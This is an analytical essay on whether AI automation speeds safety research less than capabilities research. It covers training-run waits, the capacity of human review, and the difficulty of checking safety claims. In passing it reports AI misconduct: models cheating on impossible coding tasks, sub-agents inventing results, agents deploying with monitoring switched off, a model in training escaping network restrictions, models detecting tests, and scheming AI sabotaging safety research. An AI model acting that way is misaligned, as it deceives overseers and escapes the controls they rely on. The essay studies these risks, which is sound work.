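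Five people from the interviewers' own networks are a weak basis for a forecast, and Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who expect fast progress. Their answers also mix the two kinds of shortage. One said a backlog of jobs was already waiting for chips. More chips would relieve that shortage of chip-hours, but a chain of three-day runs would be slow even in a lab with idle chips.

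### Ways round a slow run

Researchers already try most ideas on small models first, which misleads them when a method works only at scale. One interviewee said that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to give answers that people prefer, may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2 even though it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4. A team that had tried it only on the older models might have dropped it. Similarly, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in large training runs but fairly small gains in small ones.

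Testing an idea on small models of several sizes and extrapolating the trend is safer than relying on one size. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* says that researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs, but that such runs may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales. A trend can also miss a behaviour that is absent from all the small models used to fit it.

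Stopping a run early saves time but can give the wrong ranking or exaggerate a method's advantage. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, after the main stage of training, the run with growing batches had a loss (the error that training tries to reduce) 0.0166 lower than the small-batch run. After the final stage the gap was only 0.0053, and the run with large batches throughout had dropped to last place.

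A team can also modify a trained model instead of training a new one. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a small amount of chosen data, uses little computing power. One of Forethought's interviewees thought a shortage of talent limited it more than a shortage of chips, so AI labour should speed it up a lot. Changing the software around a model can take seconds, but Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, expects repeated improvements to that software to run out quickly if the model stays the same.

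An interpretability researcher found out how much the choice of model matters while working on parameter decomposition, which tries to split a network's parameters into parts that people can understand separately. The researcher's team trained toy models with many combinations of settings, studied the scores and plots, then tried more settings or changed the training method. In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, the researcher estimated that six to twelve months of improvements to tools, without better AI models, could make this work three to five times faster than it had been a year earlier. Agents would run the repetitive experiments, and people would review the most interesting results.

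Two months later the researcher cut the estimate to 1.5 to 2 times, because the team had moved from toy models to real ones. Runs that used to take less than an hour now took more than three, the scores were harder to interpret, and the team had to think harder about which variants to try.

Longer runs alone could produce a drop of this size. Suppose each round used to take one hour of running and three hours of work that agents can do. Infinitely fast agents would make the round four times faster. If the run took three hours, they would make the round only twice as fast. But the murkier scores and the extra thinking would also have lowered the estimate, so this case doesn't isolate the effect of waiting. Both estimates are also guesses about future tools, and the researcher still thought safety research could speed up more than they had once believed.

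### Retraining from scratch

When a company's AI systems improve their own successors, the slowest experiment is usually training the successor. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that, after AI has taken over all the research, retraining would slow the acceleration of progress but not prevent it.

The argument treats each round of progress as two steps, improving the software and then retraining the model. Forethought's rough median estimate is that software has to double in efficiency five times before the pace of software improvement doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, an AI company also has to halve retraining time, which it can do by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally good model with half the compute. The pace then doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead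 of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. If the pace would otherwise have doubled after one doubling of efficiency, retraining raises the requirement to two, which is a much larger delay proportionally.

Forethought also built a simple numerical model in which algorithms initially double in efficiency every month. The table shows how many months pass before software quality reaches infinity in the model. In reality, some limit would stop the growth before that point.

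| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

These delays are much longer than 20% because the numerical model starts with progress already fast and training runs still long, whereas the 20% estimate assumes that companies gradually shorten their runs as progress speeds up.

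Companies would have a good reason to do so. A long run uses more computing, but its methods and chips are out of date by the time it ends. If methods and chips together improve at a continuous rate *g*, a run of length *T* achieves something proportional to *T*·*e*^(−*gT*), which is largest when *T* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that chips give 1.35 times as much computing per dollar. That makes *g* about 1.4 a year and the longest worthwhile run 8.6 months. If algorithms doubled in efficiency every month, the same formula would give about six weeks. The likely delay is therefore closer to the middle column of the table than to the last, provided companies anticipate the acceleration.

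It remains uncertain whether runs can keep getting shorter. Ord calls the time to go once around the improvement loop the generation time, and thinks it very unlikely that companies can bring it close to zero. If each new model is twice as capable as the last and takes at least three months to produce, capability grows at most sixteenfold a year, however fast the AI researchers think. Ord shows that progress can still accelerate with a minimum generation time if each generation brings a larger improvement than the one before, but it can't approach infinity by a fixed date, whereas in Forethought's model it does.

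Nobody has measured how much these waits hold back research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* says that direct evidence on time-intensive processes is lacking. It identifies training runs of three months or more as the most significant of these processes, and says it is unclear how far post-training and more efficient training can reduce the need for such long runs. The paper suggests governments consider requiring companies to report how much time-intensive processes limit progress. Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times.

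### Which field waits longer

Capabilities research probably spends more of its time waiting for training runs. The cheaper-training project, for example, needs a full-size run to confirm its gain. If the company is already planning a large run, the confirmation adds no separate wait. But the team may lose months if the gain vanishes at that size.

Much safety research starts from a model that someone else has trained. The omission project needs a fine-tuning run and many questions, which the team can ask in parallel. Some automated alignment studies have used training loops of only 30 minutes. In such work, ten experiments in a row might take a few days instead of thirty, so faster design and analysis would raise the speedup much more.

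Some safety questions take far longer to answer. If a fault appears only in large models, the safety team has to wait until such a model exists, though it can then study the model quickly. If the fault arises during the main stage of training, testing a way to prevent it may mean repeating that stage, which takes as long as it does in capabilities research. A fault that appears only after three months of use by real people takes three months to observe. Watching thousands of users at once makes the evidence more reliable but doesn't shorten the wait.

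A few experiments of this kind can take up most of a project's time. Suppose a safety team runs nine fine-tuning experiments of six hours each, and then has to watch the resulting model in use for 90 days. The fine-tuning experiments take just over two days of running time, and the 90-day trial accounts for 98% of the total. The team can't start the trial earlier because it doesn't know which model to test until the ninth fine-tuning experiment ends.

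## Human review and the difficulty of checking safety results

Someone usually has to check an experiment's result before others rely on it. Suppose a safety team used to produce and check 10 results a week. AI now produces 100 a week, and the team can check 20 because it no longer produces results itself. Each week, the other 80 either join a queue or are used unchecked. If they queue, the backlog reaches 800 after ten weeks, and a result that arrives then waits 40 weeks to be checked.

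The team can shorten the wait by checking only a sample. The table covers 1,000 results that AI produces in ten weeks. Without AI, the team would need 100 weeks to produce and check them. The table assumes that 100 of the results contain a serious error and that reviewers notice the error in 80% of the flawed results they check.

| Share checked | Time until the last result is through | Speedup | Errors that remain |
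|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 weeks | 2 | 20 |
| 50% | 25 weeks | 4 | 60 |
| 20% | 10 weeks | 10 | 84 |
| None | 10 weeks | 10 | 100 |

With full checking, AI makes production ten times faster but the research overall only twice as fast. The higher speedups are partly illusory, because research with 84 serious errors isn't equivalent to research with 20.

Reviewers could spend a fifth of the usual time on every result instead of checking a fifth of the results properly. This would catch more errors if a quick look finds more than 16% of them. It probably would for careless mistakes, but not for errors that take hours of thought to find.

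A small sample is much better at showing whether the whole process is going wrong. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) calculate that if a quarter of a lab's contributions would fail a check, 17 random checks have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the lab needs 90 checks for the same chance. They propose that independent auditors question researchers, without AI assistance, about work the researchers are responsible for, and halt any contribution that nobody understands well enough. The proposal is untested, and even if it works, finding one failure gives the lab a reason to look harder but doesn't reveal which of the unchecked contributions are wrong.

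### A company that doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a software company where some work waited longer and much more of it skipped human review. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. (A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it goes in.)

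The data cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 who were active for at least three months, average output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. AI probably doesn't account for all of this increase. He et al. also compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and removed changes that affected everyone in the same month, which gave their main estimate of a 1.46x gain.

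The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times the baseline, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times.

| Pull requests that received | Before the rise | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These shares imply that the number of pull requests with no human review rose about ninefold. The number with a written comment grew by about two-thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment doubled. So each person's capacity for careful review seems to have stayed about the same, and nearly all the extra work was either approved without comment or not reviewed by a human.

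Delays also grew. Before the rise, 90% of pull requests that received a written human comment were finished within about 63 hours. That time rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still about 73 hours in 2026. Delays across the company fell in early 2026, but mainly because more changes bypassed careful human review.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The company didn't reverse a larger share of its changes than before. Developers opened slightly more bug fixes after AI-written changes, but they also opened slightly more new features, so they seem to have been busier. These measures would miss many defects and any slow decline in how easy the code is to maintain. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that every human check is essential. Commercial code also gets a second check when people use it, because customers complain when it breaks.

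Bodkin and colleagues found a similar decline in review in open-source AI projects run by 224 organisations. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes, and 46% as many on other changes, as they had in early 2024, before coding agents were common. The typical regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code, so comments per line would have fallen by roughly this much if reviewers had written as many comments as before. In the other open-source projects covered by *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people made with AI closed without explicit review.

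Some researchers at AI companies describe the same change in their own work. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI as saying he barely looks at raw code any more.

### Two papers that experts rejected

A reviewer can often judge a code change in minutes, but judging research takes much longer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and researchers who had written the original papers graded what the agents wrote.

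One question was whether people can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its parameters, which matters for safety because these traits affect how readily a model cheats. The other was how to detect that a model that predicts from tables of data has become less accurate because the data has changed. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented chips.

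The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to repair a fault in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. But the graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

Most of the reasons concerned judgement. Both agents started with reasonable ideas, similar to the original authors' early approaches, but dropped them after weak tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. The agent working on personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other considered six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours, and concluded that no signal inside the model could do the job better than existing methods. Its grader called this a "proof by example" fallacy, since the failure of a few signals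 doesn't show that all would fail. Neither agent started again, although both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

The agents also had AI reviewers, which noticed many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. The agents needed to redesign the research, but they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The AI reviewers had listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important.

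Poor work can also be slow to check. One grader found it "impossible to quickly distill what is noise and what is important" in the agent's paper. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because careful grading took experts days. If a review takes two working days, one full-time expert can keep up with about two agents that each write a paper every six days. Finding an expert in the exact question is also much harder than running another copy of an agent.

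Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The graders had also already answered the questions in their own way, and some members of the core team were known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. But the team repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. The study is fairly good evidence that people still had to supply research judgement in mid-2026. It doesn't show that safety research needs more of this judgement than other research does, because the agents also struggled with the question about tables of data.

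### Claims that something won't happen

Safety results may be harder to check than capabilities results because the two fields often make different kinds of claims. A capabilities team might claim that its training method lets a model reach a certain score with a third less computing power, which it can demonstrate by training the model. A safety team may need to show that a model won't do something harmful, including in situations that nobody has tested.

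Tests provide weak evidence for a claim like this. If a model behaves well in 3,000 random tests, a standard calculation gives 95% confidence that it misbehaves less than once in 1,000 uses. That still allows up to 1,000 failures in a million uses. This bound holds only if real use resembles the tests and the model can't tell the two apart.

As a hypothetical example, suppose safety and capabilities research each used to complete 10 results a week, AI can now produce 100 a week in each field, and people in each field can check 20 a week. In capabilities research, benchmarks can settle 90% of the results, so people need to check only 10 a week and the field moves ten times faster. In safety research, automated checks can settle only 30%. People must check the other 70%, which limits the field to about 29 results a week, or 2.9 times its earlier speed.

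Nobody has measured these shares. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed argument that they differ and that the difference matters for more than speed.

### How sound-looking research could mislead

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people do the alignment research for the next. The research has to end in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). The researchers worry that honest agents could produce a convincing but wrong assessment. They set aside the possibilities that the agents sabotage the work or find no solution.

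Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy tasks, which don't. People may still judge fuzzy tasks well. For example, anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't say exactly how. Fuzzy tasks become a problem when human judgement of them is systematically wrong, and they argue that a safety assessment depends on several tasks of this kind.

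One such task is deciding what a measurement means. Researchers can't safely test a powerful AI by giving it the chance to do serious harm. They have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests, signals inside the model or the behavior of weaker models, and then judge how much these reveal about what the powerful AI would do. In the omission project, the score measures how often the model leaves things out on the team's prompts. Someone has to decide whether a low rate on those prompts means the model is also candid elsewhere.

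Another difficulty is combining evidence that shares assumptions. Suppose a team starts with a 50% probability that a model is scheming, then reads ten papers that each report a result twice as likely from an honest model as from a scheming one. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption, and that a scheming model would then produce the same results as an honest one. The probability is then about 9%, and another hundred papers with the same assumption would barely reduce it. A team that treated the papers as independent would be far too confident, even if every paper reported its experiments accurately.

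Human research has these problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why errors could be harder to spot in research done by AI agents. Agents may make mistakes that a person wouldn't make, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. Agents that share training data and parameters are likely to make the same errors. Agents can also produce so much research that people have to review it in a hurry, and some of it may eventually use arguments that no human can follow.

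Another reason is that developers train AI systems on human approval, which removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose AI-written papers contain 100 errors, and reviewers would notice 80 of them. If training removes 70 of those 80 and none of the other 20, reviewers will find only 10 errors and still miss 20. The papers have improved, but reviewers who find so few errors may conclude that few exist and rely on the papers too heavily. Training could also do direct harm if it rewards agents for presenting wrong results persuasively.

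In most sciences, later work exposes mistakes, as when experiments and new theory overturned the widespread nineteenth-century belief that light travelled through an invisible aether. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't rely on this, because an overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous AI before anyone finds the error. They conclude that agents must learn to do these fuzzy tasks well the first time, and that the leading methods for teaching them have unsolved problems.

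The weakest part of the argument is the claim that AI errors will be harder to catch than human ones. To show that AI systems make errors, Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, but they accept that people can catch many current errors fairly easily. The experts also confidently rejected both of the papers that Kirgis and colleagues studied. This is only mildly reassuring, because a study that relies on people to find errors can't include the ones they miss. The argument about shared assumptions is stronger because it doesn't depend on agents being worse than people.

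### Work that only argument can check

Much safety research has these problems to a lesser degree. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people can evaluate it. Safety and capabilities research both include all three.

| How people judge the work | Capabilities research | Safety research |
|---|---|---|
| By a number that should go up or down | Error in predicting text | How often a model cheats on a task |
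| By experiments or formal proof | Finding out why a training method works | Finding out how a model represents a concept |
| By thinking and arguing | An overall plan for building general AI | An account of how a future AI might cause harm |

Carlsmith calls the last kind conceptual research. People have a good record of judging experimental science, where disputed interpretations usually lead to testable predictions. Their record is much weaker in philosophy or forecasting, where disagreements can last for generations. He therefore worries most about evaluation failures in conceptual alignment research, although he says it isn't yet clear that this kind will be much harder to automate in practice.

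But he thinks a lot of alignment research is ordinary experimental science, about as hard to judge as biology or physics. He also doubts that people need major conceptual advances before they can build AI systems that do alignment research as well as the best humans. Experimental work might be enough. Labs could then use automated experimental research to improve their methods for judging conceptual work.

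The omission project fits his description. If critics suspect that the model has only learned to recognise the test, the team can check by writing new prompts that look nothing like the old ones. A good experiment can turn a vague worry into a prediction, so the amount of safety research that depends on argument alone isn't fixed.

Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues less than he seems to. He accepts that judging whether an AI is safe enough to use is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into an estimate of the risk. So most individual results could be easy to check while the final judgement remained hard. How much this slows safety research depends on whether people need that judgement once for each new model or at many points along the way.

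### Asking a precise question

Someone also has to turn a safety concern into a question that an experiment can answer. David Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that this step and judging which research directions matter are now the main bottleneck in alignment research.

| Kind of work | Example | Africa's forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a specified task | Run a standard set of tests on a new model | Nearly full automation within 6 to 12 months |
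| Open-ended technical work | Design a new test for flattery | Varies by subject, slower where results are hard to verify |
| Formalization | Define "deceptive alignment" precisely enough to test for it | About twofold help, with no big jump within 18 months |
| Strategic judgement | Decide whether a line of research is worth pursuing | Probably the last to be automated |

AI can already suggest twenty possible definitions of deceptive alignment (roughly, a model's tendency to behave well only to avoid correction), but a researcher still has to decide which one describes the danger. A reliable test for the wrong definition can still miss what people are worried about. Africa says three of his team's five research programmes have not found the right precise questions.

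If formalization and judgement originally took 30% of a project's time and everything else became almost instant, the project would run about 3.3 times faster. Making formalization and judgement twice as fast would raise that to 6.7 times. But this assumes that researchers formalize no more questions per project than before. Faster experiments may answer the old questions so quickly that researchers need new ones more often.

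Africa's forecast for specified tasks fits what Kirgis and colleagues found a few months later, when agents did the engineering unaided but failed at open-ended research, even though people had already chosen and formulated the questions for them. But Africa's evidence on formalization is mostly conversations with other researchers and his own experience, and he knows of no good benchmark for it. The agreement among the three sources also counts for less than agreement among separate groups would, because Africa works at the same institute as Bowkis and colleagues, commented on their paper, and graded one of the two papers for Kirgis and colleagues.

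He lists several things that would change his mind. One is a tool that quickly derives testable predictions from a proposed definition, which would make formalization much easier to check and so easier to automate. Another is finding that AI can replace research taste with a long enough search, as has happened with some kinds of human intuition in games.

### Whether capabilities research has the same trouble

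Benchmarks mislead capabilities researchers too. Carlsmith points out that AI systems already cheat on the kinds of coding tasks that capabilities research depends on. An AI might also flatter a company's leaders by endorsing a bad plan for building more capable systems. These failures slow capabilities research, so companies have a strong commercial reason to find better ways of judging AI work, which safety researchers can then use.

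This weakens the case for a large gap between the fields but probably doesn't remove it. A company that trusts a misleading benchmark will discover and correct the mistake when its next model disappoints customers or a large training run goes badly, though this can be expensive. If a company wrongly trusts a safety result, the model may seem fine until a situation arises that the result didn't cover. Carlsmith himself warns that evaluation failures in other fields might have lower stakes, and that solutions developed for the rest of science could come too late.

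Commercial pressure is also likely to improve some kinds of checking more than others. Companies will pay for tools for checking whether code works or whether a drug is promising, but they have less reason to pay for better judgement about unlikely disasters unless regulators or customers demand it.

### Whether judging is easier than producing

People can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have produced. Checking a proof usually takes less time than finding it, and the same may be true of research. If so, AI reviewers could sort through most of the results and leave people with a manageable number to check.

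In the example of 100 results a week, suppose an AI reviewer flags 8 of the 10 flawed results and wrongly flags 9 of the 90 sound ones. People can check all 17 without extra delay. If they catch 80% of the errors in the results they check, as before, about 3.6 flawed results get through each week, less than half the 8.4 that get through when people check 20 at random.

Kirgis and colleagues found some evidence that AI systems can judge research better than they can produce it. The agents' own reviewer kept rejecting papers that the agents couldn't fix, and it noticed many of the same faults as the experts. But it was too generous, mostly returning a "weak reject" for papers that the human graders rejected outright. One of the outside AI tools recommended accepting early drafts. Because both papers were bad, the study can't distinguish a good judge from one that rejects everything. A useful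 reviewer must also recognise good work, or people will have to check everything it rejects.

In safety research, producing a claim can be easier than judging it. An agent can写 in a moment that a model is safe, but checking this might take months. Africa reports a view from Google DeepMind that evaluating alignment may be fundamentally harder than achieving it. That could be true if, for example, a fairly simple training method produced a trustworthy model but nobody could tell it apart from an untrustworthy one.

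An AI reviewer based on the same model as the agent that did the research might share the agent's blind spots. If it therefore flagged only 2 of the 10 flawed results, people checking the flagged results would find no more errors than if they checked 20 results at random.

### When the researcher may be untrustworthy

People usually judge research partly by who did it and how. In Carlsmith's example, a reader might trust a string theory textbook because of what they know about the professors who wrote it. Similarly, a lab has usually seen its staff's earlier work and has good reason to think they are trying to find the right answer. It has much less reason to think this about an AI, so its reviewers have to examine the work itself more closely.

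Kirgis and colleagues found some grounds for trusting the agents they tested. In five cases, agents to which the main agent had delegated part of the project invented or misrepresented results, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft. The researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more impressive conclusion, and the agents abandoned attractive claims when their experiments didn't support them. The agents made mistakes of judgement but otherwise reported their results fairly.

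A scheming AI would be a harder problem, because it could choose where to put the errors. The team that checks a random fifth of its results catches 16% of ordinary errors. But a scheming AI needs only one flaw in a result that an important decision depends on, and it could hide that flaw where it expects reviewers to be weakest. It could also behave well in the experiments that people use to decide whether to trust it.

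Sabotage is a danger in capabilities research too, but there it usually has a visible effect. If an AI deliberately weakened a new training method, the model would score lower than it should, and a rival company might notice the missed opportunity. In safety research, successful sabotage could go unnoticed, because a sound result and a sabotaged one may both indicate that the model behaved well.

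A lab also can't simply rely on one generation of AI to assess the next. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe, the first agent must not be scheming, and each later assessment relies on agents that earlier assessments approved. If each assessment independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that five in a row are right is only 77%. An early mistake could corrupt all the later assessments, because an untrustworthy agent would then help produce the evidence about its successors.

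Capabilities research can often use an AI without trusting its motives, since a benchmark score means much the same whoever wrote the code, provided the test is secure. Safety research can do the same for results that people can reproduce and test independently. Before relying on the AI's other results, people have to establish whether it is trustworthy, which is one of the main questions in safety research.

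## Which human gates are unavoidable and which are chosen

A human gate is inherent if a lab can't replace the person with present AI systems without losing quality. It is chosen if the lab could replace the person but doesn't, for reasons of safety, law, accountability or habit.

A human gate is inherent if removing the person today would make the results worse, and chosen if the results would be just as good but nobody would be accountable for them.

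A lab can test whether a human gate prevents common mistakes by letting some work skip it and comparing the outcomes. This trial is much less useful for rare disasters. If a person prevents one disaster in every 1,000 decisions, a trial of 100 decisions without them has about a 90% chance of showing no difference. So a gate can look like a formality because nobody has observed enough decisions to see what it prevents.

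### Five gates

| Gate | What the person adds today | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the research question | Better choices than an AI system would make | Inherent |
| Approving a large training run | A judgement about danger, and someone to answer for the decision | Chosen, apart from the judgement |
| Reviewing code | Little on routine changes, more on code that runs safeguards | Mostly chosen |
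| Accepting a safety claim | A judge whose honesty doesn't depend on the claim | Inherent |
| Releasing a model | A judgement about danger, and someone to answer for the decision | Chosen, apart from the judgement |

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested dropped promising ideas too early, even though people had set their questions. Agents that also chose the questions would probably do worse. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) divides the work that companies pass to AI agents into execution, review and decision-making, and finds that companies have handed over decision-making the least. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful job left for a person was to set the direction.

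Human review of routine code looks mostly like a choice. At the software company that He and colleagues followed, about a third of changes were merged without human review by April 2026, and quality did not drop suddenly. Code that runs a lab's safeguards is a harder case, because no customer complains when a monitor stops working. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have already launched deployments with monitoring switched off.

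Approving a training run and releasing a model both require a judgement about danger and permission to go ahead. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top management approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. An AI system with the same evidence could give the permission without making the model better or worse. The company would lose only a person who could explain the decision and take the blame. But the judgement about danger is inherent, because it means accepting a safety claim.

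A company can also approve a model's release without establishing whether the model is safe. 80,000 Hours (2026), a non-profit that covers risks from AI, reports that OpenAI released its model Astra even though researchers testing it had told the company they couldn't determine whether it was safe. About half the time, Astra detected that it was in a test.

### When a gate changes kind

An inherent gate becomes a chosen one when AI gets good enough that the person adds little. Suppose a human reviewer catches 80% of the errors in code, an AI reviewer catches 60%, and their mistakes are independent. Together they miss 8 errors in 100, while the AI alone would miss 40, so few labs would drop the human. If the AI catches 99%, it misses 1 error in 100 alone and 0.2 with the human's help. A lab might reasonably decide this difference isn't worth the wait. The change is gradual, and when a lab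 can do without the person depends on how serious an error would be.

Many smaller decisions in research have already changed in this way. Anthropic reports that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% to 26% between February and August 2026. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general request. People still supervise, correct and approve the work, but they no longer have to make every decision along the way.

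Sometimes a person stays at a gate but no longer affects the decision. Pistillo and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and the people using them chose that option 86% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would have chosen it unaided. But if the agents caused most of those choices, the people were only approving decisions that the agents had made.

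Companies could measure how well their human reviewers catch flaws by planting some. American airport security inserts images of fake weapons into screeners' X-ray feeds to see how many the screeners spot. Pistillo and colleagues suggest giving deliberately bad proposals to the people who approve AI agents' plans and counting how many they reject. No company has published such a test of its human reviewers, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers add.

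A chosen gate can become unavoidable again. If a lab replaces a person with an automated test and its models then learn to recognise the test, the lab may need the person back.

### Trust that safety research has to supply

Suppose the team with the omission problem wants an AI system to decide whether its fix works. The team needs a reason to believe the system will judge honestly and well. That belief is itself a safety claim that someone has to accept. If a second AI accepts it, the team needs a reason to trust that one too. The chain has to end with people, or with evidence that doesn't depend on an AI's honesty.

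Transformer describes removing human checks from safety research as a chicken-and-egg problem. People can stop checking only when they trust the AI that does the research, but they are supposed to learn from that research whether to trust the AI.

An AI system may also struggle to earn that trust through a record of good judgement. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that alignment research may lack tasks whose outcomes people can safely observe. A lab can check an AI's advice about a new training method by using the method, but using a powerful model isn't a safe way to check a claim that it is harmless.

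Existing tests are a poor substitute for such a record. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish production models from models trained to be misaligned.

Some automation may still be possible despite the circularity. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, hopes to start with a model that is about as good as people at alignment research and that people trust more than themselves to do it. He considers this much easier than aligning a system smarter than people. If it worked, people would still have to make sure they could trust that one model, which is difficult, but they could then let it check many other results. That would save a lot of human time, provided they were right to trust the model.

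### When institutions are the slow part

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that automated alignment research depends on institutional capacity and that structural barriers limit it more than intelligence does. The paper disputes the view that a lack of AI capability limits alignment research, so that the research will speed up as AI systems become more capable and more dangerous. Some researchers and forecasters have concluded from this view that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

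If that's right, a lab can't make up for lost time by waiting for a better model. Suppose it takes 18 months to train reviewers, agree on what counts as good evidence and arrange access for outsiders. A lab that starts this work at the beginning of a 12-month critical period won't finish in time, however capable its AI is. People could shorten the wait by starting early, but neither better AI nor a decision to drop such delays would remove them, so they don't fit either kind of gate.

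The claim that intelligence isn't the main bottleneck seems too strong for the AI systems of mid-2026, because experts in Kirgis and colleagues' study rejected the agents' papers mostly for poor judgement. The claim may become more accurate as the agents' judgement improves.

### What an added gate costs capabilities research

A human gate raises *f* because the wait doesn't get shorter when the other steps speed up. Suppose a capabilities project used to last 100 days, with ten of them spent on slow steps, as in the invented Amdahl's law example. The company then adds an 11-day safety review, during which the project stops.

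| | Before automation | Automated steps 10 times faster | Automated steps 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 days | 19 days | 10.9 days |
| With an 11-day review | 111 days | 30 days | 21.9 days |
| Increase | 11% | 58% | 101% |

The slow steps now take 21 days instead of 10, so *f* has in effect risen from 0.1 to 0.21. With the other steps 10 times faster, the speedup over the original 100 days falls from 5.3 to 3.3. The ceiling falls from 10 to 4.8.

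A safety project that used to take 100 days, including 30 on slow steps, would take 37 days with the same tools. The review therefore cuts the capabilities team's pace from 1.9 times the safety team's to 1.2 times. An 18-day review would make the two teams equally fast.

This works only if safety research continues during the review. If the safety project also stops for 11 days, it takes 48 days and the capabilities team's lead is 1.6 times. Safety teams often use the same models and computers as capabilities teams, so a company that stops everything will slow both.

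The delay a gate causes also depends on how often it occurs. An 11-day stop once a year takes up 3% of the year, but an 11-day review in every project would make each project 58% longer.

### The gates of 2026

OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models twice in 2026. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI cited its agents' attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability. The company's rules require safeguards during the development of such a model, even if it is never released.

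These measures also delayed safety research. OpenAI paused many kinds of work until it could move them to more secure computers. It gave priority to moving safety and alignment work, which is a way to slow capabilities research more than safety research.

The second stop followed an incident on 20 September, when a model in training got past network restrictions and gained limited internet access. According to Pistillo and colleagues, a monitoring system flagged the behavior within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training of its most capable models for 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI has since built a control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an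 order.

During the September pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more regular gate. Developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI called this an aspiration, because safety cases for AI can't yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

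IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that under OpenAI's proposal, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. The managers in charge of training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. The guidelines don't cover deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

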